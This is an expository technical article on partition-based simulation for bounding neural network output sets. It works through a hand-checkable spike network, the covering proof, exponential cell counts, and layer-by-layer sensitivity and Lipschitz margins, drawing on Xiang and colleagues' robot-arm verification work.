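# Partition-based simulation methods for bounding the output sets of neural networks

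## The problem of bounding everything a network can output

Partition-based simulation finds limits on what a neural network can output over a region of inputs. A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a chain of simple arithmetic. Running it on one input takes little computation, but a region holds infinitely many inputs, so they can't all be run. Partition-based methods cut the region into finitely many small pieces, run the network on one input from each, and widen each result by a margin that covers the outputs for every other input in the piece. Together, the widened results contain everything the network can output on that region.

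The usual reason for wanting such limits is safety. In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) brought the approach to neural networks and tried it on a model of a robot arm with two joints. Their network predicts the position of the end of the arm from the two joint angles. All its training data came from angles between 75 and 105 degrees. The predicted position must stay inside a fixed rectangle even when the angles occasionally stray as far as 60 or 120 degrees, which good behaviour on the training range doesn't guarantee.

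### A network, its inputs and its outputs

A feedforward network sends numbers through a sequence of layers, always forwards. Each layer takes the vector x that the layer before it produced and computes

y = σ(Wx + b),

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases, and σ is an activation function that acts on each entry separately. Each entry of y is the output of one neuron. The most common activation in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(−3) = 0 and ReLU(2) = 2. Xiang and colleagues ask only that the activation function never decrease as its argument grows, and ReLU, tanh and the logistic function all pass. The last layer often has no activation at all, as in the ReLU networks that Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study. It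 is then just a weighted sum plus a bias.

Here is a complete network of that kind, with one input, three hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = 50[ReLU(x − 0.48) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.52)].

Below x = 0.48 all three neurons return 0, so f(x) = 0. Between 0.48 and 0.5 only the first neuron is active, and the output rises with slope 50 until it reaches 50 × 0.02 = 1. Past 0.5 the second neuron adds a slope of −100, so the output falls with slope −50 and returns to 0 at x = 0.52. Beyond that point the three terms cancel, so the output stays at 0. The graph is a flat line with one spike, 1 high and 0.04 wide. Later sections reuse this spike network because a method's results on it can be checked by hand.

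The *input set* is the bounded set of inputs over which someone wants to analyse the network. It is the interval [0, 1] for the spike network and a square of angle pairs for the robot arm. The *output set*, which many papers call the reachable set, is the set of all outputs the network produces on the input set. The spike network's output set is [0, 1] because its output takes every value from 0 to 1 as it rises to the top of the spike.

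### Three ways of measuring distance

With several inputs or outputs, "close" needs a definition. The *infinity norm* of a vector is the largest absolute value among its entries, so the vector (0.3, −0.7) has norm 0.7. Under this norm, the points within distance 0.1 of a given point fill a square in two dimensions and a cube in three, which suits a method that works with boxes.

A *Lipschitz constant* limits how fast a function can change. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by d never moves the output by more than L times d. The function 3x − 2 has Lipschitz constant 3. Any larger number is also a valid limit, but "the" Lipschitz constant usually means the smallest one, which is 50 for the spike network. That network is flat on 96 per cent of its input set, but the constant reflects only the other 4 per cent, which is a weakness of the concept.

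The exact constant is hard to compute for larger networks. Froese and colleagues prove that computing it is NP-hard for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, under norms including the infinity norm. NP-hard means, roughly, that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large instance in a manageable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. However, a guaranteed upper limit on L is often enough. The algorithm in *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes the exact constant if it runs to the end, and still gives guaranteed upper and lower limits if it is stopped early.

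The *Hausdorff distance* compares two sets. Find the point of A that lies farthest from B, then the point of B that lies farthest from A, and keep the larger of the two distances. In symbols, as Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, write it,

d_H(A, B) = max{ sup over a in A of d(a, B), sup over b in B of d(b, A) },

where d(a, B) is the distance from the point a to the nearest part of B, and "sup" is the largest value (or, if there isn't one, the limit that the values approach). The intervals [0, 1] and [−0.2, 1.3] are 0.3 apart. The interval [0, 1] and the single point 0 are 1 apart, even though the point lies inside the interval, because the far end of the interval is 1 away from it.

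### Why settle for a bound

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, on each of which it is a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The spike network has only four regions, so its exact output set can be computed by hand. This becomes impractical for larger networks because the number of regions can grow rapidly with network size. A network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons can have about 19 trillion regions.

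Better algorithms can't be expected to solve the general case efficiently. Froese and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network with one output ever produces a value above zero, even if the network has only one hidden layer. If the depth can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input. Approximating the network's maximum to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and particular networks may be much easier, but they explain why most of the field gave up on exact output sets as a general goal.

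People instead compute an *outer bound*, a set that is certain to contain the output set. The intervals [−0.2, 1.3] and [−1000, 1000] are both outer bounds for the spike network, but the first is more useful. Xiang and colleagues compare outer bounds by their Hausdorff distance from the true output set, with a smaller distance being better. Because an outer bound contains the whole output set, this distance measures only how far the bound extends beyond it.

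The other option is an *inner estimate*, a set built from sampled outputs alone. Running the spike network at 0, 0.49 and 1 gives outputs of 0, 0.5 and 0, so the inner estimate is {0, 0.5}. It contains only values that the network produces, but it misses the top half of the output set.

Some methods fill in the space between sampled outputs, so their estimates can include points outside the true output set. For example, a network that maps x to (x, |x|) for inputs from −1 to 1 has outputs that form a V. Running it at −1, 0 and 1 gives the three corners of a triangle, and the filled triangle contains the point (0, 1), which the network never outputs. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, therefore guarantee that their filled-in estimates stay inside the true set only when that set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its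 points.

### What each kind of set can prove

A safety requirement divides the possible outputs into a safe region and an unsafe region. The network is safe on the input set if none of its outputs for that set fall in the unsafe region. An outer bound contains all of these outputs, so if it does not overlap the unsafe region, the network is safe on the input set.

If the spike network's output must stay below 1.5, the outer bound [−0.2, 1.3] proves that it does. When the requirement is a list of linear inequalities, as in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), we check it by comparing the bound's greatest extent in each inequality's direction with the permitted limit. The robot arm's rectangle needs four such comparisons.

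A bound that violates a requirement doesn't prove that the network violates it. For example, if the output must stay below 1.2, the network meets the requirement, but the bound [−0.2, 1.3] extends past 1.2. The bound alone isn't enough to determine whether the part above 1.2 contains real outputs or is only excess.

Samples can disprove safety but cannot prove it. Every sampled output belongs to the output set, so a single one in the unsafe region shows that the network is unsafe, and the input that produced it is a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network. If no sample lands there, an untested input might still produce an unsafe output. Xiang and colleagues combine sampling with an outer bound in one algorithm. It returns UNSAFE if some run from the input set violates the requirement, SAFE if the outer bound misses the unsafe region, and UNCERTAIN otherwise. The UNSAFE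 and SAFE verdicts are never wrong. A method whose positive verdicts are always correct is called *sound*, and *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), covers only sound methods.

The annual competition for network verification tools relies on the same asymmetry. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a tool's report of a violation if and only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample.

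Rounding complicates even that check. Earlier editions allowed counterexamples a small numerical tolerance, so a true property could appear to have a counterexample. In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. A tool still gets full points for a counterexample whose output violates the requirement only if a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, but that counterexample no longer counts as evidence against a tool that reported a proof. Most verification theory, including the argument about outer bounds above, assumes exact arithmetic.

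### Ten runs that find nothing

A natural way to sample the spike network is to divide [0, 1] into ten equal intervals and run the network at each midpoint (0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95). The spike begins at 0.48 and ends at 0.52, so the two nearest midpoints, 0.45 and 0.55, both miss it, and all ten runs return exactly 0.

The inner estimate is therefore the single point 0. Its Hausdorff distance from the true output set is 1, the full length of that set. If the output was required to stay below 0.8, the network violates the requirement for every input between 0.496 and 0.504. The ten runs do not reveal this violation, since a network that returns 0 everywhere would have produced the same results.

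The spike is contrived, but someone who has only the ten outputs cannot rule it out. Xiang and colleagues faced the same problem with the robot arm. Their first outer bound extended beyond the safe rectangle, so the verdict was UNCERTAIN. They then ran 5,000 random inputs and found no unsafe output. They still declined to call the network safe, reasoning that no finite number of runs would be enough. Instead, they computed a tighter outer bound, which fit inside the rectangle.

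Partition-based simulation uses the same ten runs, but each one represents its whole interval, or *cell*. The method widens each run's output by a margin at least as large as the biggest change that can occur inside the cell. In the cells on either side of 0.5, that margin has to be at least 1, so the outer bound includes the top of the spike even though no run came near it.

### Where the approach came from

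The idea came to neural networks from the study of dynamical systems, such as circuits and vehicles, whose state changes over time according to a differential equation. Engineers test these systems by choosing a starting state, simulating the path that follows, and checking whether it enters a bad region. The starting state is rarely known exactly, so there are infinitely many possible paths.

In *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2007), Donzé and Maler proposed drawing a tube around each simulated path, wide enough to hold every path that starts nearby. If the starting neighbourhoods cover all possible starting states and no tube touches the unsafe region, the system is safe. In one of their tests, on a linear system with 50 variables, a single path was enough to prove safety. When the edge of the unsafe region was moved slightly, the algorithm needed 63 paths before it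 found an unsafe one.

The proof depends on the width of the tube. Donzé and Maler estimated it from the path's sensitivity to its starting point, which gives the exact width for linear systems but only an approximation for nonlinear ones. Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan (2013), in *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, pointed out that this approximation can err in either direction, so a tube might be too thin and the proof invalid. They wrote that simulations by themselves offer "almost no formal guarantees". They asked the user to supply a *discrepancy function*, a guaranteed upper limit on how far apart two paths can drift, which shrinks to zero as their starting points come together. Their tool, C2E2, used this limit to turn simulations into proofs. Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, showed how to compute such limits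 automatically. They also explained that every method of this type must widen the path enough to cover a whole neighbourhood, yet the widening must become arbitrarily small as the neighbourhoods shrink, or the method will be unable to prove properties that hold only by a small margin.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson name C2E2 among their inspirations. They replace the simulated path with a run of the network, and the discrepancy function with the *maximum sensitivity*, which is the largest change in the output when the input moves by at most a given distance from a given point. Networks are easier to handle in one respect, since there is no differential equation to solve and all the weights are known, so the margin can be computed from the layers themselves. Liu, Strong and colleagues call the method MaxSens in their survey. Splitting a box of inputs and judging the parts separately is still in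 use. The verifier VeRAPAk, the subject of *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026), keeps a queue of boxes whose status is unknown and works through it until it has classed every part of the original box as safe or unsafe, or runs out of time.

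## Dividing the input set into cells

To support a proof, the cells must be finite in number and together cover the whole input set. Each cell must have a shape that makes a bound easy to compute, and must come with a valid cell bound, meaning a set that contains the network's output for every input in the cell.

### What goes wrong without each requirement

If the cells leave a gap, the result may miss outputs from that gap. Suppose the cells cover [0, 1] except for the inputs between 0.49 and 0.51. The gap is only 2 per cent of the input set, but every output of the spike network above 0.5 comes from inside it, so even perfect cell bounds would miss the top half of the output set. Leaving out the cells' edges can also create a gap. The spike reaches its full height only at the input 0.5, where the cells [0.4, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.6] meet. If both cells left out their edges, neither would contain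 that input.

The number of cells must be finite for the computation to end. If each input were its own cell, the margin would be zero and the union of the results would be exactly the output set, but finding it would take infinitely many runs. Xiang and colleagues (2017) divide the entire input space into equal cubes and keep only those that intersect the input set. Finitely many remain because the input set is bounded. Algorithms that split cells as they go also need a stopping rule. The algorithm in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), which bounds a function's maximum, caps the number of boxes. That number can grow exponentially from one round to the next where the function is flat around its maximum.

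The shape of the cells matters because the computer has to bound the outputs of every cell, perhaps millions of times. The cells are usually boxes, which are defined by a lower and an upper limit for each input. The largest value of a weighted sum over a box is easy to find by taking the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative one. The verifier α,β-CROWN depends on the same fact. It finds a linear function that stays below the quantity of interest everywhere in a box, then computes that function's minimum from the box's limits (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*).

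Using the network's linear regions as cells would give exact bounds, but there can be far too many of them. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that a single flat-sided shape entering a ReLU layer of k neurons can come out as 2^k shapes, each of which can split again in the next layer. With boxes, each layer turns one box into one box, so the number of boxes depends only on the initial division. The bound is looser, however, because the box around a layer's outputs usually contains points that the layer never produces.

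Unlike testing, this method needs a valid bound for each cell. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a testing method that divides the inputs into boxes and generates one test for each. The ten midpoint runs of the spike network also test one input per box, and all ten return 0. According to the survey, such testing provides a provable guarantee once the boxes are small enough relative to the network's Lipschitz constant.

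For the spike network that constant is 50. The *radius* of a cell is half its width, here 0.05, so outputs in a cell differ from the output at its centre by at most 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. The ten runs therefore prove that every output lies between −2.5 and 2.5, although this bound is too loose to be very useful. A margin of 0.5 would give a tighter but incorrect bound, because the spike rises to 1.

### Why the union contains every output

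Let X be the input set, f the network, C₁, …, C_N the cells, and B_i the bound on cell C_i. The covering result is:

If the cells C₁, …, C_N cover the input set X, and each set B_i contains the network's output f(x) for every x in C_i, then the union B₁ ∪ … ∪ B_N contains the output set f(X).

Every output lies in at least one of the cell bounds. To prove this, take any y in the output set. By definition, some input x in X produces y. The cells cover X, so x lies in at least one of them, say C_i. The bound B_i is valid for that cell, so it contains f(x), which is y.

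This is the main result of the 2017 paper, where Xiang and colleagues state it for cubic cells and one particular kind of cell bound. If x_i is the centre of the cell and r its radius, their bound is

B_i = { y : ‖y − f(x_i)‖ ≤ ε(x_i, r) },

where the norm is the infinity norm and ε(x_i, r) is a margin that they compute layer by layer to cover the maximum sensitivity. Every input in the cell is within r of the centre, so its output is within ε(x_i, r) of the centre's output, and the bound is valid.

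The proof requires only that the cells cover the input set and that the bound for each cell is valid. The cells can differ in size, and their centres can lie outside the input set. Having a finite number of cells with a convenient shape makes the calculation possible, but the proof's logic doesn't depend on it. In their first example, Xiang and colleagues divided a square of side 1 into 25 cells, computed the bound, and then ran the network on 10,000 random inputs. All the outputs fell inside the bound. Such a check can expose a programming mistake, but it doesn't strengthen the proof.

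### Overlapping cells

*Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models* (Xiang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2018) defines a partition as a finite collection of sets with three properties: each set lies inside the input set, their interiors don't overlap, and together they cover the input set. (The paper's formula for the second property has a union sign where it needs an intersection sign.) The proof above uses only the third property.

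Suppose the cells [0, 0.6] and [0.4, 1] cover the input set [0, 1]. Both cells contain the spike, and the exact output bound for each is [0, 1]. The union of these bounds is still correct. The only drawback of the overlap is that the computer analyses the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 twice.

Overlapping cells can waste a lot of computation when a network has many inputs. If neighbouring cells overlap by half their width, each dimension needs about twice as many cells, so a problem with ten inputs needs about 2^10, or roughly a thousand, times as many. This is a good reason to avoid overlap, but overlap doesn't make a method unsound. The sound verifier AI2, for example, splits sets inside the network according to which neurons are active, and Liu and colleagues point out that the pieces may overlap once AI2 has enclosed them in simple shapes.

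### Input sets that are not boxes

An input set can have any shape, so it may not divide neatly into boxes. In their 2018 paper, Xiang and colleagues enclose the input set in the smallest box that contains it, cut that box into a grid, and discard every cell that lies entirely outside the input set.

A disc of radius 1 fits exactly inside a square of side 2, and cutting each side of the square into ten gives 100 cells. Only the four corner cells miss the disc. Of the 96 that remain, 60 lie wholly inside the disc and 36 extend past its edge or only touch it. Their total area is 3.84, which is 22 per cent more than the disc's. With twenty divisions per side, 352 of the 400 cells remain and the excess falls to 12 per cent.

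These edge cells violate the first condition in the paper's definition, which requires every cell to lie inside the input set. The algorithm correctly keeps them, because removing them would leave parts of the input set uncovered. However, the cell bounds then cover some inputs outside the set, so the result may include outputs that no permitted input produces.

For example, suppose the spike network's input set is [0, 0.47], where the output is always 0, and the cells have width 0.2, starting from 0. The third cell, [0.4, 0.6], overlaps the input set, so it must be kept, but it also contains the whole spike. Even with exact cell bounds, the outer bound is therefore [0, 1], although the true output set contains only 0.

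In this case, trimming the last cell to [0.4, 0.47] fixes the problem. If the input set is a box, the trimmed cell is also a box, so trimming causes no difficulty. The 2018 method never needs trimming for a box, because it divides the box into equal pieces. The 2017 method can produce cells that extend beyond the input set even when that set is a box. For example, the robot arm's two angles each span π/3, or about 1.047 radians, and cells of radius 0.05 are 0.1 wide. Covering each range takes 11 cells, which span 1.1 radians, so the bound also covers about 3 degrees beyond each angle's range.

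A disc is harder to divide into cells, because a trimmed cell would have a curved side and the simple rule for boxes would no longer give its exact extremes. The alternative is to use smaller cells near the edge. *Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2021) does this for the set of positions and orientations in which a polygonal robot fits among obstacles, which has no simple formula. The method starts with a large region and divides it into pieces. It keeps a piece if the robot fits everywhere in it, discards it if the robot fits nowhere in it, and splits it if the robot fits in only part of it or the answer is unclear. It also keeps any unresolved piece that is narrower than a chosen tolerance.

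They prove that the resulting cells cover every placement in which the robot fits and extend past the true set by no more than the tolerance in each coordinate. Their limit on the number of steps is inversely proportional to the cube of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance multiplies the limit by eight. Any method of this kind should keep the doubtful pieces by default, because a missing cell can invalidate the proof, while an unnecessary one only loosens the bound.

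### Three verdicts

The 2017 algorithm turns the cells into a verdict as follows:

1. Run the network at the centre of each cell. If an output is unsafe and that centre lies in the input set, return UNSAFE.
2. If no run settles the matter, compute all the cell bounds. If none of them overlaps the unsafe region, return SAFE.
3. Otherwise, return UNCERTAIN.

A SAFE result is sound because, by the covering result, the union of the cell bounds contains the network's output set. An UNSAFE result is sound because it is based on a counterexample. An UNCERTAIN result leaves open whether the network is safe.

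Step 1 requires a cell's centre to lie in the input set because some cells extend beyond it. In the earlier example, with input set [0, 0.47] and three cells, the third cell's centre is 0.5, which is outside the input set, and the network returns 1 there. If the output must stay below 0.8, the algorithm would return UNSAFE without this condition, even though the network returns 0 for every permitted input. With the condition, the algorithm goes on to check the cell bounds, finds that one overlaps the unsafe region, and returns UNCERTAIN.

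The algorithm can also return UNCERTAIN when the network is unsafe. With the same requirement on the full interval [0, 1], it returns UNCERTAIN after the ten midpoint runs because the runs miss the spike but the cell bounds include it.

Smaller cells can sometimes prove safety when larger ones do not. Xiang and colleagues tested a network on an input region measuring 3 by 0.2, with a requirement that its first output stay between −3.7 and −1.5. The result was UNCERTAIN with 15 cells of radius 0.1 and SAFE with 60 cells of radius 0.05. For the robot arm, the first bound used 121 cells of radius 0.05, and the tighter bound that proved safety used 729 cells of radius 0.02.

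Other versions handle the negative verdict differently. The 2018 algorithm returns only SAFE or UNCERTAIN, so it never reports a violation. Liu and colleagues use the labels "holds", "violated" and "unknown", and warn that "violated" can be wrong if it rests only on an outer bound. The 2017 algorithm avoids this problem because its UNSAFE verdict always comes from an actual run.

The union of the cells' output bounds does not overlap the unsafe region exactly when none of the individual bounds overlaps it, so a verifier can check the cells one at a time and set aside those that pass. VeRAPAk does this, as does the algorithm in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which treats the network as safe only when every cell has passed. α,β-CROWN reports its result as "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

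*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) presents an algorithm that searches for a region of states where a suitable choice of control can keep a system forever. The algorithm returns a collection of boxes with a proof that they form such a region, or the empty set if it finds none at the chosen resolution. An empty result doesn't prove that no such region exists, since the algorithm might find one with a finer division.

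### Counting the cells

A cell of radius r is 2r wide, so covering a length s takes s/(2r) cells, rounded up. A box with side s in n dimensions therefore needs

⌈s/(2r)⌉^n

cells, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. A square of side 1 with cells of radius 0.1 needs 5² = 25, which matches the first example in the 2017 paper.

The general formula in that paper is wrong. Xiang and colleagues give the count as ⌈1/(2r)⌉^n for the set of all points with norm at most 1. Under the infinity norm, each coordinate of such a point can run from −1 to 1, so the box has side 2 and the count should be ⌈1/r⌉^n. The printed formula is right for a box of side 1. The 2018 paper divides the same side-2 box in two dimensions into 400 cells of radius 0.05, which matches the corrected formula, whereas the printed one gives 100. The printed count can be too small by a factor of 2^n, which is 4 in two dimensions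 and 1,024 in ten.

For a box of side 1, the counts are:

| Number of inputs | Radius 0.25 (2 per side) | Radius 0.1 (5 per side) | Radius 0.05 (10 per side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,125 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9,765,625 | 10 billion |
| 784 | about 10^236 | about 10^548 | 10^784 |

The last row corresponds to the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 greyscale image, a common size for test images of handwritten digits. Splitting each pixel's range in two is far too coarse for a useful bound, but it already produces more cells than any computer could process.

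Faster hardware does little to offset the growth in the number of cells. The cells are independent, so a computer can process many at once, and Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN processes tens of thousands of boxes simultaneously on a graphics processor. But with ten divisions per side, a ten-thousandfold speedup allows only four more inputs in the same running time. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method's running time scales well with the number of layers and poorly with the number of inputs. With many inputs, a grid fine enough to give tight bounds has too many cells to process. No method that relies only on running the network can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

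One way to reduce the count is to divide some inputs more finely than others. Both Xiang and colleagues and Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, choose a separate number of divisions M_i for each input. The grid then has

M₁ × M₂ × … × M_n

cells, and fewer remain if some of them miss the input set. Suppose a network has ten inputs but its output depends strongly on only two. Ten divisions for each of those two and one for each of the others give 100 cells, compared with 10 billion for ten divisions throughout. The cell bound must then allow for the full range of the eight undivided inputs, so the saving is worthwhile only if those inputs have little effect.

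The cells in such a grid are no longer cubes, so a single radius doesn't describe them well. A margin based on the largest half-width would still be valid but wider than necessary. The 2018 papers instead carry a lower and an upper limit for each input through the network. *Closing the Loop* (2026) builds its grids from a finite list of values for each input. These values don't have to be evenly spaced, so the cells can be narrow in one part of an input's range and wide in another.

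## From one run to a bound for the whole cell

The covering result assumes a valid bound for each cell. One way to get such a bound is to compute a margin around the network's output at the cell's centre.

### Maximum sensitivity

Xiang and colleagues base their margin on the maximum sensitivity. For a network f, an input x and a radius r, it is

ε(x, r) = max ‖f(x + Δ) − f(x)‖ over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ r,

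with the infinity norm in both places. For the spike network, ε(0.45, 0.05) = 1, because the top of the spike is just within reach.

Earlier research on neural networks used "sensitivity" to mean the expected change in the output when the inputs and weights change at random. This average helps in choosing weights and architectures, but a proof requires the worst-case change.

The definition doesn't provide a way to compute the number. Computing it exactly requires finding the network's most extreme outputs on the cell, which is the original problem on a smaller set. The problem is much easier for a single layer, so Xiang and colleagues work through the network one layer at a time.

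### The calculation for one layer

Suppose each value entering a layer can differ by at most d from its value in the centre's run. For the first layer, d is the cell's radius. Take a neuron with weights w₁, …, w_n whose pre-activation (the weighted sum plus the bias) is z in the centre's run.

1. If the incoming values change by Δ₁, …, Δ_n, the pre-activation changes by w₁Δ₁ + … + w_nΔ_n. No term can exceed d times the absolute value of its weight, so the total change is at most s = d(|w₁| + … + |w_n|). The change reaches s when every incoming value moves by the full d in the direction of its weight's sign.
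2. The pre-activation therefore ranges from z − s to z + s. The activation function σ never decreases, so the neuron's output is lowest at z − s and highest at z + s. Its largest deviation from the centre's run is the larger of σ(z + s) − σ(z) and σ(z) − σ(z − s).
3. The largest deviation among all the neurons in the layer becomes d for the next layer.

The value of d after the last layer is the margin. Xiang and colleagues write these steps as four optimisation problems and suggest standard software for the first two, which find z + s and z − s. They add that the solutions can be worked out in advance, and step 1 gives the resulting formula. With this formula, the whole calculation takes little more work than a second run of the network.

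For a network with a single layer, the result is exact. Each neuron reaches its largest deviation at some input in the cell. The infinity norm depends only on the neuron that deviates most, so it doesn't matter that different neurons may need different inputs.

In a network with two or more layers, each layer after the first adds up the deviations of many neurons. The calculation allows all of these deviations to be as large as possible at once, in whichever directions make the total largest. Often no single input can produce that combination. The final d is then only an upper limit on the maximum sensitivity, although Xiang and colleagues write it as an equality. Their proof that the outer bound is valid still holds, because it needs only an upper limit.

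### When deviations cancel

The spike network shows how large the excess can be. In the cell [0.9, 1], all three hidden neurons are active, and moving the input by 0.05 moves each of them by 0.05 in the same direction. The output weights are 50, −100 and 50, so the three changes cancel and the output stays at 0. The layer-by-layer calculation uses the size of each change but ignores that the neurons move together. It therefore allows the first and third neurons to rise while the second falls, which gives a margin of 0.05 × (50 + 100 + 50) = 10 and a bound of [−10, 10].

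The excess can also compound from layer to layer. For example, a layer might turn two numbers a and b into a + b and a − b, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU active. Each result can move by twice the incoming radius, so the calculation doubles d, which is correct for one layer. But applying the layer twice gives 2a and 2b, apart from the biases, so the true radius doubles over two layers while the calculated one quadruples. After ten layers, the true radius has grown 32-fold and the calculated one 1,024-fold. Liu and colleagues identify this accumulation as a weakness of the method.

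### One cell worked through

The first example of Xiang and colleagues is a network with two inputs, five hidden tanh neurons, two outputs without an activation function, and randomly drawn weights. One of the 25 cells in their grid is centred on (0.1, 0.1) and has radius 0.1, so it covers both inputs from 0 to 0.2. The network's output at the centre is (−2.691, 1.404).

The fifth hidden neuron has weights 0.7408 and −0.7948 and bias −0.6768. At the centre its pre-activation is −0.682, and within the cell it can move by 0.1 × (0.7408 + 0.7948) = 0.154. Applying tanh to the two ends gives −0.684 and −0.484, compared with −0.593 at the centre. The same steps for all five neurons give:

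| Neuron | Pre-activation at centre | Can move by | Output at centre | Output range | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.012 | 0.172 | 0.766 | 0.686 to 0.829 | 0.081 |
| 2 | −0.809 | 0.100 | −0.669 | −0.721 to −0.610 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.421 | 0.075 | −0.398 | −0.459 to −0.333 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.323 | 0.060 | 0.312 | 0.257 to 0.365 | 0.055 |
| 5 | −0.682 | 0.154 | −0.593 | −0.684 to −0.484 | 0.109 |

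The output layer then combines these five values. Liu and colleagues describe three ways to pass them on, each enclosing the values in a different box.

**One common radius** is the calculation described above. The method uses the largest deviation, 0.109, as the radius for all five neurons. The absolute weights of the first output add up to 4.344 and those of the second to 4.463, so the outputs can move by up to 0.472 and 0.485. The larger figure becomes the margin for both. This method takes the least memory, since each layer needs only one number, but Liu and colleagues leave it out of their implementation because their software stores a full box anyway.

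**One radius per neuron.** This bound uses each neuron's own largest deviation. The weights of the first output are 0.828, 0.684, 1.065, −0.030 and 1.737, so its margin is 0.828 × 0.081 + 0.684 × 0.059 + … = 0.367. The second output's margin is 0.394. Most of the improvement comes from no longer applying neuron 5's deviation to neurons 1 to 4.

**Plain intervals.** Both previous boxes are symmetric around the centre's run, but the neurons' ranges are not. Neuron 5 can rise by 0.109 but fall by only 0.091, because tanh flattens as its argument moves away from zero. Interval propagation tracks the lower and upper limits separately, giving intervals with half-widths of 0.339 for the first output and 0.362 for the second.

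The interval form doesn't use the centre's run, since the limits follow from the cell's edges and the weights. The run is still worth doing because it might reveal a counterexample. A later paper, *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020), switched from the maximum sensitivity to interval arithmetic and used the runs instead to guide the division into cells.

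Throughout this cell, the first output rises with the first input and falls with the second, and the second output does the reverse. Both outputs therefore take their extreme values at the corners (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). Running the network at these corners gives exact ranges of −2.818 to −2.526 for the first output and 1.148 to 1.627 for the second, with half-widths of 0.146 and 0.240. The exact maximum sensitivity is 0.256, the second output's drop from 1.404 to 1.148. The common-radius calculation gave 0.485, nearly twice as much.

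Even the intervals are much too wide, almost entirely because they leave out the cancellation between neurons. A small increase in the first input affects the first output through all five neurons, at rates of −0.325, 0.367, −0.616, −0.012 and 0.834. These rates add up to 0.249, but their absolute values add up to 2.154. The rates for the second input cancel very little, adding up to −1.208, while their absolute values add up to 1.229. Multiplying the sizes of the two net rates by the radius gives 0.1 × (0.249 + 1.208) = 0.146, which is the true half-width. Using the absolute values of the individual rates instead gives 0.338, almost exactly the interval's half-width, so the curvature of tanh barely matters in a cell this small.

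### A Lipschitz constant as the margin

The margin can also be the cell's radius multiplied by the network's Lipschitz constant under the infinity norm, as in the earlier calculation for the spike network, 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. The same constant applies to every cell, so it needs to be computed only once.

The least computationally demanding way to get a Lipschitz constant for the network is to multiply the constants of its layers. This works because the constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants, a rule given in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). Under the infinity norm, a weight matrix's constant is its largest row sum of absolute weights. The activation function contributes a factor of 1 for ReLU and tanh, and 1/4 for the logistic function. Luo and colleagues point out that some earlier work used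 1 for the logistic function. The resulting bound is still valid, but over ten layers it is about a million times larger than the bound obtained with 1/4.

In the worked example, the two matrices have norms of 1.719 and 4.463. Their product is 7.67, so the margin is 0.767, which is worse than all three boxes. When no activation has a slope above 1, the product never gives a tighter bound than the layer-by-layer calculation. Both use the same row sums, but the layer-by-layer calculation also accounts for places where an activation is flatter than its maximum slope. On the spike network's cell [0.9, 1] there are no such places, and both give 10.

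For piecewise linear networks, the exact Lipschitz constant over a region is the largest norm among the linear maps the network applies there. *ExLipBaB* searches for this norm by splitting the input space into ever smaller polyhedra, always dividing the one with the highest upper bound on the norm.

A widely used compromise, LipSDP, bounds the constant under the ordinary Euclidean norm, or 2-norm. When a neuron's pre-activation changes, its output changes by between α and β times as much, where α and β are the activation's lowest and highest slopes. Each neuron gives one such inequality, and LipSDP searches for the combination that proves the smallest constant. The search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices, and the matrix grows with the network's depth. The related method ECLipsE replaces this program with a series of small problems, one per layer. According to *Scalable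 Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE is nearly as tight in tests and its memory use doesn't grow with depth. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, solves each small problem with a formula, but its bound is usually looser. Newer variants recover some of the lost tightness.

### Constants for a single cell

All these constants have to account for the network's steepest part, even in cells where the network is flat. A *local* Lipschitz constant has to hold only within one region, such as a cell of the partition. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that the product bound can be arbitrarily loose compared with the local constant around a given input.

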